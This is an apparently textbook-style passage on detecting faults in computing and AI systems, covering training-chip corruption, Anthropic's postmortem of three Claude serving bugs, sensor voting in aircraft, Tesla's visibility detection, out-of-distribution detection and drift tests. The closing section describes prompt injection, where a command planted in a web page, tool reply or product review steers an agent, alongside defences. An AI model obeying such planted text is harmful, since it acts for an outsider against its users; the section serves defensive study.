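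On jobs with about 10,000 GPUs, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. Most of the incidents it found had not triggered the training software's own alarms, which check for infinite or undefined values. Other methods later found only one corruption that AEGIS had missed, though that count excludes any errors that every method missed.

### Three faults in the servers running Claude

Software that runs a model can corrupt its answers even when every chip works. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

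| Fault | Effect | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Some requests went to servers set up for a much longer context window | Sonnet 4 | Began 5 August; fix released from 4 September |
| Wrong server settings | Unsuitable tokens became likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer or syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
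| Compiler bug | The most probable next token could disappear from the choices | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Began 25 or 26 August; removal began 4 September |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more severely because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong server, the system tended to send their later messages there too.

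The compiler bug involved rounding. Claude ran partly on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and calculated token probabilities in bfloat16. The compiler converted some of the operations to 32-bit arithmetic, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens as most probable, and the program sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic had put a workaround in place in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

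This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Rerunning it on another TPU with the same compiler might have reproduced the mistake, so a useful comparison needed a different kind of hardware or different software.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. A fault that misrouted 0.8% of requests could lower a score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request failed. A score of 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so nobody could have distinguished such a drop from chance.

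The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one, and added tests for unexpected characters before new software goes live. It has developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. An evaluation on a separate test server could not have caught the routing fault, because its requests would not have passed through the faulty router.

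## Detecting faulty sensors

Even when its chips and software work perfectly, a system can produce wrong results because a sensor has supplied a false measurement. Ice can block an aircraft's pressure tube, and fog can hide the road from a car's camera. A monitor usually has no direct access to the true value, so it has to compare the reading with other information, such as what is physically possible, the readings of other sensors, or the predictions of a model of the system.

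### Range and rate limits

The range checks that catch impossible outputs also work on sensor readings. Many industrial sensors send readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The scale starts at 4 so that the system can distinguish a broken wire, which carries no current, from a low reading.

A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast. If a heater can warm a tank by at most 2°C a minute, a jump from 60°C to 75°C in one minute points to a faulty sensor. Too little change is also suspicious. A working sensor's readings usually fluctuate slightly, so an identical value for an hour suggests that the sensor or its software has frozen.

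The monitor must also handle the readings that follow the jump. Suppose the faulty sensor stays at 75°C. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one will raise one alarm and then accept the false value, because it has stopped changing. A better monitor compares each new reading with the last good one, 60°C, and allows for 2°C of warming per minute. But after eight minutes the tank could have reached 75°C, so this test can no longer reject the reading.

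### Comparing duplicate sensors

Suppose two sensors measure the same pressure and normally agree to within 3 units. If one reads 101 and the other 140, at least one must be wrong, but the two readings alone don't show which. Their average, 120.5, is wrong if either sensor is right.

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity and read 100, 101 and 140. The system can discard the 140 because the other two nearly agree, or it can use the median (the middle value), which is 101. The mean would be about 114. One bad reading can shift a mean by any amount, but it can't move the median outside the range of the two good readings.

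This vote works only if at most one sensor is wrong. If the true pressure is 140 and two sensors read about 100 because the same blocked pipe feeds both, the vote discards the only correct reading. The three readings would be the same if the true pressure were about 100 and only the third sensor were wrong, so the readings alone can't show which case applies. If each sensor fails independently on 1 flight in 1,000, two or more of the three will fail on only about 3 flights in a million. A common-cause failure like the blocked pipe can make that rate much higher.

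Discarding a sensor also leaves only two. The system can detect the next disagreement but can't resolve it by voting.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver can check its measurements without duplicating any of them. It estimates its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. From these measurements it calculates four unknowns: the three coordinates of its position and the error in its own clock. Four measurements are enough for this, but they will normally fit some position exactly even if one is false. A fifth provides a check, because five measurements will generally fit a single position only if they are all accurate. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

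The receiver can detect a fault with five satellites, but it needs six to find and exclude the faulty one. It does this by leaving out each satellite in turn and checking whether the remaining measurements are consistent. With five satellites, each check uses four measurements, which are consistent even if one is false. With six, each check uses five measurements, which are consistent when the receiver has left out the faulty satellite and normally inconsistent when it has left out a good one.

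In general, detecting a single fault takes at least one more measurement than there are unknowns, and identifying the faulty sensor takes at least two more. The pressure example has one unknown, so it needs two sensors for detection and three for identification.

These are minimum numbers. If the satellites are poorly spread across the sky, a large error in one signal may hardly affect the fit. An attacker who imitates all the satellites consistently can also create a false position that fits every measurement.

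### Qantas Flight 72

Three sensors don't help if the software combines their readings badly. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched nose-down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traced this to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down.

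The aircraft had three units supplying this measurement, and the other two worked normally throughout. The failure went like this:

1. While all three values agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. Unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes. When unit 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two units, the computers ignored the current values and used a stored one for 1.2 seconds.
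3. Unit 1 sent another spike 1.2 seconds after an earlier one, just as the computers stopped using the stored value.
4. The false value entered the calculation, and the computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down.

For example, if the true angle was 2° and the spike was 50°, the average of units 1 and 2 would be 26°, but the median of all three would still be 2°.

The first command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

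The faulty unit flagged some of its other data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid. According to the ATSB, its processor had probably attached the angle-of-attack label to the value of a different measurement. The unit's built-in tests covered almost all potential faults, but not this one. After a restart it worked normally, and investigators never established what had triggered the fault. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier.

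Reviews, tests and simulations during the aircraft's development had not found the weakness in the computers either. The weakness caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours, rare enough to meet the certification rules for a hazard of this severity. Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit would not affect it, according to the ATSB (2011).

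### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one at a time. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. If the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly for as long as the error lasted.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the left angle-of-attack sensor had read about 21° higher than the right one. They concluded that a repair shop had set the left sensor wrongly before the airline installed it. MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software, used the left sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after takeoff,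 killing all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° in under a second, while the right sensor's stayed near 15°.

A range or rate limit could have rejected the Ethiopian reading, since an airliner does not fly at a 74.5° angle of attack just after a normal takeoff. The constant error on the Lion Air aircraft would have been harder to catch that way, but comparing the two sensors would have exposed both faults. The 737 MAX had a warning for such disagreements, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked.

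In the design that US regulators approved in 2020, the software compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5° or more. It can't identify the faulty one, but it doesn't have to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The A330's computers need an accurate angle of attack to work properly, so they have to identify the faulty source and use the others.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

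A monitor can also check a sensor against a calculation. For example, a car's computer can predict the car's speed from its previous speed and its acceleration, then compare the prediction with a wheel sensor's reading. The difference between the measured and predicted values is called the **residual**.

Some difference is normal, because neither the sensor nor the prediction is exact. The monitor therefore squares the residual and divides it by its usual variance, which measures how widely it varies when everything is working:

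score = (reading − prediction)² / variance

If the prediction is 20 metres a second, the reading is 26 and the variance is 4, the score is 6²/4 = 9. When normal errors follow a bell curve, a healthy sensor scores above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the variance were 36, the same difference would score only 1 and the reading would pass.

A 1% false alarm rate is high for a test that runs continuously, since at ten readings a second it gives about six false alarms a minute. Requiring three high scores in a row reduces this to about one every 28 hours if the errors are independent, but it also delays the alarm when a fault is real. The test also misses some faults. A sensor that adds 6 to every reading will pass about a third of single tests, because random noise sometimes brings its reading closer to the prediction.

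When a test uses several sensors, the monitor combines their residuals into a single score that accounts for how their errors normally vary together. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises with the number of independent residuals and is 9.21 for two.

A high score may also mean that the prediction is wrong. If a wheel spins on ice, its sensor may correctly report a wheel speed that corresponds to 26 metres a second while the car moves at 20. The prediction is wrong because it is based on the false assumption that the tyre grips the road. To distinguish a faulty sensor from a wrong prediction, the system needs several residuals that depend on different sensors and assumptions. Diagnosing a fault across many modules also relies on such residuals.

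### Why a slow drift can escape

Many systems use each new reading to improve the next prediction. This reduces random errors, but it also lets a sensor that goes wrong slowly pull the prediction along with it. Suppose the true value stays at 20 and the system updates its prediction by a fifth of each residual:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.2 × residual

The sensor starts to drift upward by 0.1 with every reading. With random noise left out and a variance of 4, the test gives these results:

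| Readings since the drift began | True value | Sensor reading | Prediction | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 20 | 21.0 | 20.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

After 100 readings the sensor is wrong by 10, but its score is only about a hundredth of the alarm threshold. A sudden error of 10 would have given a score of 25 immediately. The residual stops growing at 0.5 because the prediction then rises by 0.1 per reading, as fast as the sensor's output.

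One remedy is to average the residuals over a long period. Random errors tend to cancel out, while drift keeps shifting the residuals in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the first 200 residuals would average about 0.49, and the standard deviation of that average for a healthy sensor would be 0.14. This scores about 12 and raises an alarm, but by then the sensor is off by 20.

A faster remedy is to keep the suspect sensor out of the prediction. If another source supplies a steady prediction of 20 with the same variance, the score passes 6.63 after 52 readings, when the sensor is wrong by 5.2. This works only if the other source doesn't drift too.

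### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

Cameras are harder to check in these ways because fog, dust or low sun can impair several at once, so their outputs may match even when they all miss the same obstacle. An image with no visible car could show an empty road or one where fog hides a car.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to observe the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was impairing the cameras. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility. It published its initial findings on 18 March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

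NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert that comes one second before a collision is of little use to a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. At 108 km/h, the car will cover the remaining 30 metres in that second and hit the obstacle at full speed.

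Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

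NHTSA then moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency said the available data raised concerns about both the original and updated software, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

We can't tell from nine crashes how often the software fails, because nobody has published how many times it detected poor visibility and warned the driver in time. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that limitations Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The agency still calls the defect "alleged".

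Tesla defends its reliance on cameras. In Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called AI with cameras "the right move" and criticised the cost of the larger set of sensors on Waymo's driverless cars. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said that month that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. Tesla's website states that drivers must actively supervise FSD. But NHTSA has collected public statements that suggest fewer limits, including Musk's reply to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

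In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could help settle the matter. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers the number of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and the thresholds behind them. The agency also asked what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real problems. It asked, too, about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because even an early, correct warning fails if the driver doesn't notice it.

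Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and unnecessary braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

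## Detecting data unlike the training data

Accurate sensors don't prevent errors when the input is unlike anything in the model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. Given a picture of a dog, it may answer "truck" with high confidence even though the camera and software are working as designed, because some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars also fit the dog.

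Researchers call inputs like the training data in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution (OOD). In semantic shift, an OOD input belongs to a class the model never learned, such as dogs, so every answer the model can give is wrong. In covariate shift, the input belongs to a familiar class but looks different from the training examples, like a cartoon of a truck, and the model may still answer correctly.

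A monitor can check each input as it arrives, or it can test the whole stream of inputs for change. If a hospital's patients gradually become older, no single patient looks unusual, but a model trained on younger patients may become less accurate.

### Scoring a single input

The simplest score is the model's highest class probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. A classifier computes a number z, called a logit, for each class c and converts the logits into probabilities:

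p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all the classes k. The monitor takes the largest p(c) and flags the input if it is too low.

Another approach measures how far the input lies from the training examples. Before choosing a class, a neural network reduces the input to a list of numbers called features. The monitor computes the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features v, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

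distance² = min over c of (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, this is the same calculation as a sensor's residual score, done for each feature and added up.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs uses two features. Cats average (−2, 0) and dogs average (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The second feature doesn't help separate cats from dogs, so the classifier uses only the first and gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4 × first feature)). If both groups follow a bell curve, at least 95% of cats and dogs have a squared distance below 5.99.

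| Input | Features | Highest class probability | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (2.5, 0.2) | 99.995% | 0.41 |
| Dog that looks rather like a cat | (0.1, 0) | 60% | 3.61 |
| Aeroplane | (3, 4) | 99.999% | 65 |
| Fox | (2, 0.3) | 99.97% | 0.36 |

A monitor that flags probabilities below 90% would flag the odd-looking dog and accept the aeroplane. The distance score correctly accepts the dog and flags the aeroplane, which is eight standard deviations from the average dog in the second feature. Neither score flags the fox, whose features are like a dog's.

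### Obvious and subtle differences

Researchers test these scores by mixing familiar images with images from other collections. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the OpenOOD benchmark, which takes its familiar images from ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Images from SSB-hard and NINCO differ subtly from these ("near" OOD), while those from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O differ obviously ("far" OOD). Besides AUROC, papers usually report "FPR@95", the miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5%.

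*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector built on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Its results show how much harder subtle differences are:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Difference | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | Obvious | 0.967 | 18% |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | Subtle | 0.842 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Obvious | 1.000 | 0% |
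| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other small photographs) | Subtle | 0.918 | 37% |

The score may miss a difference that is obvious to a person. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for small classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, where the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.82 on the two "near" collections but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the four "far" ones. With ImageNet classifiers, adding information about class averages to this score improved it greatly on obvious differences, especially Textures, but consistently made it worse on SSB-hard, a loss that an average over all the collections could hide.

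In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Their annotators found that 655 showed something identifiable from outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled an electric ray. Another 962 contained an object from the 1,000 classes. The annotators could not settle the remaining 980, so even people find it hard to tell whether some images belong to a known class.

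Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores for detecting unfamiliar images on each of eight classifiers trained or adapted for ImageNet. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best combination of score and classifier missed 64% of the 655 test images. They also tested models that compare images with text, but every combination missed at least 51%. The test is deliberately hard because it contains only images that had passed ImageNet's human checks under the wrong label. Most unfamiliar images that a deployed system receives should be easier to detect.

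Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had been trained on memos. After Balachandran retrained the model without them, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

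Li and colleagues argue that these scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs because they do not measure whether an input is unlike the training data. A low class probability means the model is unsure which familiar label to choose, and a large distance means the input produced unusual features. Either can happen with a familiar input, and an unfamiliar input may cause neither.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier may be uncertain which label applies. When Li and colleagues used classifier uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The same kind of score did no better than chance on the "striped" images in the Textures dataset, because the models were as confident on them as on familiar images. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96%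 accurate on familiar data, but a detector based on its uncertainty missed more than 90% of examples from two other datasets at a 5% false alarm rate.

Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that distinguish new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

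To find out how much information the features contain, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor can't do this because it has no unfamiliar examples in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC for the largest model tested stayed below 0.95 on a collection of images that differed subtly from the familiar ones. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, since a more complex classifier might get more from the same features. Practical scores did worse than the linear classifier. Using only the most informative combinations of features raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others.

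Several proposed remedies have similar limits:

- **Training on examples of unfamiliar data.** Teaching a model to be unsure of a chosen set of outliers improved detection on most collections. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, where a correct answer was still possible.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like the familiar classes.
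- **Modelling how common each input is.** Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in familiar data. But 2 is about 7 times as likely to arise in unfamiliar data as in familiar data, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. A model of the familiar data alone gives both the same score.

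Balachandran supports part of this argument. In 19 tests without the memo mistake, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. But Balachandran also notes that an error in the benchmark caused the memo failure, which disappeared once the error was corrected, so a poor score doesn't always show a limit of the method.

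Even a perfect OOD detector would flag some right answers, such as a cartoon truck that the model classified correctly, and accept some wrong ones, such as a familiar kind of photograph that the model misclassified. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 models, and in some cases the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore treats OOD detection and the prediction of wrong answers as complementary, and assesses them together. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers should test a detector on familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and on familiar classes whose appearance has changed, as well as on new classes.

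### What familiar examples can and cannot teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error achievable by any rule in its class. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a specified set.

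If that collection includes every possibility, detection is not learnable for any useful class of rules, because inputs like the training data can overlap with inputs unlike it. Suppose some dogs and some foxes produce identical features. The best rule accepts those features if they come from dogs more often than from foxes in use, and rejects them if they come from foxes more often. The training data contain no foxes, so more training data can't show which rule is better.

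Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this, under mild conditions, for classes of rules with limited complexity and infinitely many possible inputs. For fully connected neural networks, a basic design, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that a guarantee about unlimited training data has little practical value. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on where an operator sets the threshold.

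Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough in general to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm may use as many examples as it needs for each case. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They also show that detection is learnable under a stronger assumption, that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. A monitor can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example, so that it never accepts an unfamiliar input and wrongly rejects fewer familiar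 ones as the training data grow. In practice, nobody knows τ for inputs that have not yet appeared, and for subtle differences it may be close to zero.

### Betting that the stream has changed

A monitor that checks many inputs can detect changes too small to notice in any one of them. But repeated testing gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If it runs an independent test every day with a 1% false alarm rate, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days.

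A sequential test based on betting avoids this problem. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use one that works as follows:

1. The monitor gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the difference between the model's prediction and the true value.
2. It computes p, the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. If 5 out of 100 are, p is 0.05. A random rule breaks ties. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
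3. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the next value of p. A bet on low values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
4. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100.

If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair and the average stake stays at 1. If the monitor stopped betting as soon as the stake reached 100, and 2% of runs got that far, those runs alone would bring the average stake to at least 2, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If the data do change and every p is 0.1, the stake passes 100 after 14 cases, because 1.4¹⁴ is about 111.

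The monitor splits its stake between bets on low values, bets on high values and no bet, and adjusts the split based on past results. Prinster and colleagues also offer a version with a weaker guarantee, for operators who can tolerate occasional false alarms. If nothing changes, this version runs for at least a chosen number of cases, on average, before its first false alarm. It usually detects real changes sooner than the stricter version.

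A plain version of this test also raises alarms about harmless changes. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, a model that predicts sepsis may stay just as reliable. WATCH adapts by estimating how much more or less common each kind of patient has become, then weighting the older cases to match. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone, which helps to identify the cause of an alarm:

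| Test on inputs alone | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | The inputs have changed, but the system has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | The inputs have changed too much for it to adapt |
| Detects no change | Alarm | The right answer for the same input has changed, for example because a new microbe affects children more severely |

The second row is less certain than the others because both kinds of change may have happened together. The weights may also be inaccurate, and the 1% limit applies to the adapted test only if the weights are correct.

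Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases the main test needed to raise an alarm after a harmful change. The average was 116 for data on medical spending, 190 for bicycle hire and 173 for superconductors. An earlier method with the same 1% limit, which tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range, needed 537, 603 and 803.

The theory in the first four versions of the paper mistakenly omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. The fifth version gives a counterexample to the earlier theory with three observations. According to Prinster and colleagues, the condition holds in the setting they tested, so the practical results remain valid.

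The main test needs true outcomes, which may arrive days or months after the prediction. Until then, the operator can only test the inputs. This can show that the data have changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an operator cannot determine a model's accuracy from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Even knowing exactly how common every input is would not be enough, because the same inputs could have different right answers.

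Suppose a program diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the original data, 20 of every 100 patients are ill. Shadows appear in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 healthy patients, so the program is right 88% of the time. At a new hospital, 45% of scans show a shadow. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Patients who are ill | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
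| A patient with a shadow is as likely to be ill as before, and so is a patient without one | 33% | 82% |
| Ill and healthy patients are as likely to have shadows as before, but more patients are ill | 50% | 85% |
| The illness is as common as before, but a new scanner adds false shadows to healthy patients' scans | 20% | 67% |

The scans look the same in all three cases. The first explanation relies on the usual assumption behind covariate shift, that the probability of each answer being right for a given input hasn't changed. It also requires the new inputs to stay within the range of the old ones. The second relies on "label shift", in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Either assumption is enough to calculate the accuracy. But Garg and colleagues show that a method that is correct under one can be wrong under the other, and that the unlabelled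 data isn't enough to tell which one holds.

Garg and colleagues also developed a practical way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence. They use labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the share that are wrong. If a model gets 10% of familiar questions wrong and 10% of its answers to them have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of its answers on new data fall below 0.7, its estimated accuracy is 75%. In tests on corrupted images, new versions of existing datasets and new subgroups, this estimate was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

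This method assumes that confidence and error will stay related in roughly the same way when the data changes. In the earlier example, it would count the classifier's answer as correct, because the classifier was 99.999% sure that the aeroplane was a dog. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some kinds of change.

The more direct solution is to have people label some of the new data. Garg and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive in many settings, especially if the data keep changing, but a small random sample can rule out some explanations. With 200 labelled scans from the new hospital, the estimated accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 67% from 82% but not 82% from 85%.

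## Detecting false documents, corrupted tool results and planted instructions

A false document can look exactly like a true one, so a detector that flags unfamiliar data will usually accept it. Tools can also return false results without reporting an error. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes a calculator that returned 205 instead of 25 and a map service that found no grocery stores in populated areas.

Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in a retrieved web page or a tool's reply can act as a command. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) treats a model as a function with one input for instructions and another for data, and measures how much a command's effect depends on which input contains it. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to strengthen this dependence by giving the same word different internal representations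 in instructions and in data. This may help a model recognise a command in the data, but not a false statement.

Bad text can have at least four causes, and each tends to leave different evidence:

| Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A reference page misprints a dose | The original contains the error, so fetching it again changes nothing, but independent sources disagree |
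| Stale data | A page names the previous chancellor | The value matches older records, and the page has an old date |
| Accidental corruption | A tool drops half the rows | The agent's copy differs from the stored original, or the totals don't add up |
| Deliberate planting | A product review contains a command to the agent | An outsider could edit the text, and it addresses the model or benefits its writer |

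### Recording where information came from

A provenance record lists an item's source, its date, who could have edited it and which tool call returned it. The harness should write the record, because a model can invent a source as easily as a fact. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports finding three emails from Alice about a deadline. A record can show that the agent called the email service and got three results, but someone still has to read the emails to know whether they concern the deadline.

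If an item turns out to be false, the record also shows what else came from the same source. The record can't show that a source is right, and models don't always use it well. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models favoured recent information more consistently than information labelled as reliable. A program can apply a rule more strictly than a model, for example by rejecting any price more than a day old.

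Provenance also matters when comparing sources. Three news sites that copied one press release count as one source, just as three pressure sensors on one blocked pipe do. Extra documents can reduce a model's overall accuracy even when they make it less likely to adopt a false value. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found this with GPT-4o and Claude Opus when it gave them four additional documents per question.

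### Comparing a document with the model's knowledge

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, at least one of them is wrong. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use Bayes' theorem to weigh them. Given that the two disagree,

odds that the document is right = prior odds × P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | model right)

The odds are the probability that the document is right divided by the probability that the model is right. The prior odds depend on how often each has been right in similar conflicts. If the disagreement tends to be the same size whichever one is wrong, the last fraction is 1, and the size doesn't help determine which is right.

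Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that gives a document more weight the more the document changes the model's predictions. False documents received an average weight of 0.375 when Llama 3.1 8B had learned the right answer and 0.367 when it hadn't. In 267 cases where the model had learned the right answer and the document was false, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

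Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude Opus on 1,294 questions. When the model's own answer was correct and the document was false, GPT-4o adopted the false value 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, each model kept its own wrong answer about 4% of the time.

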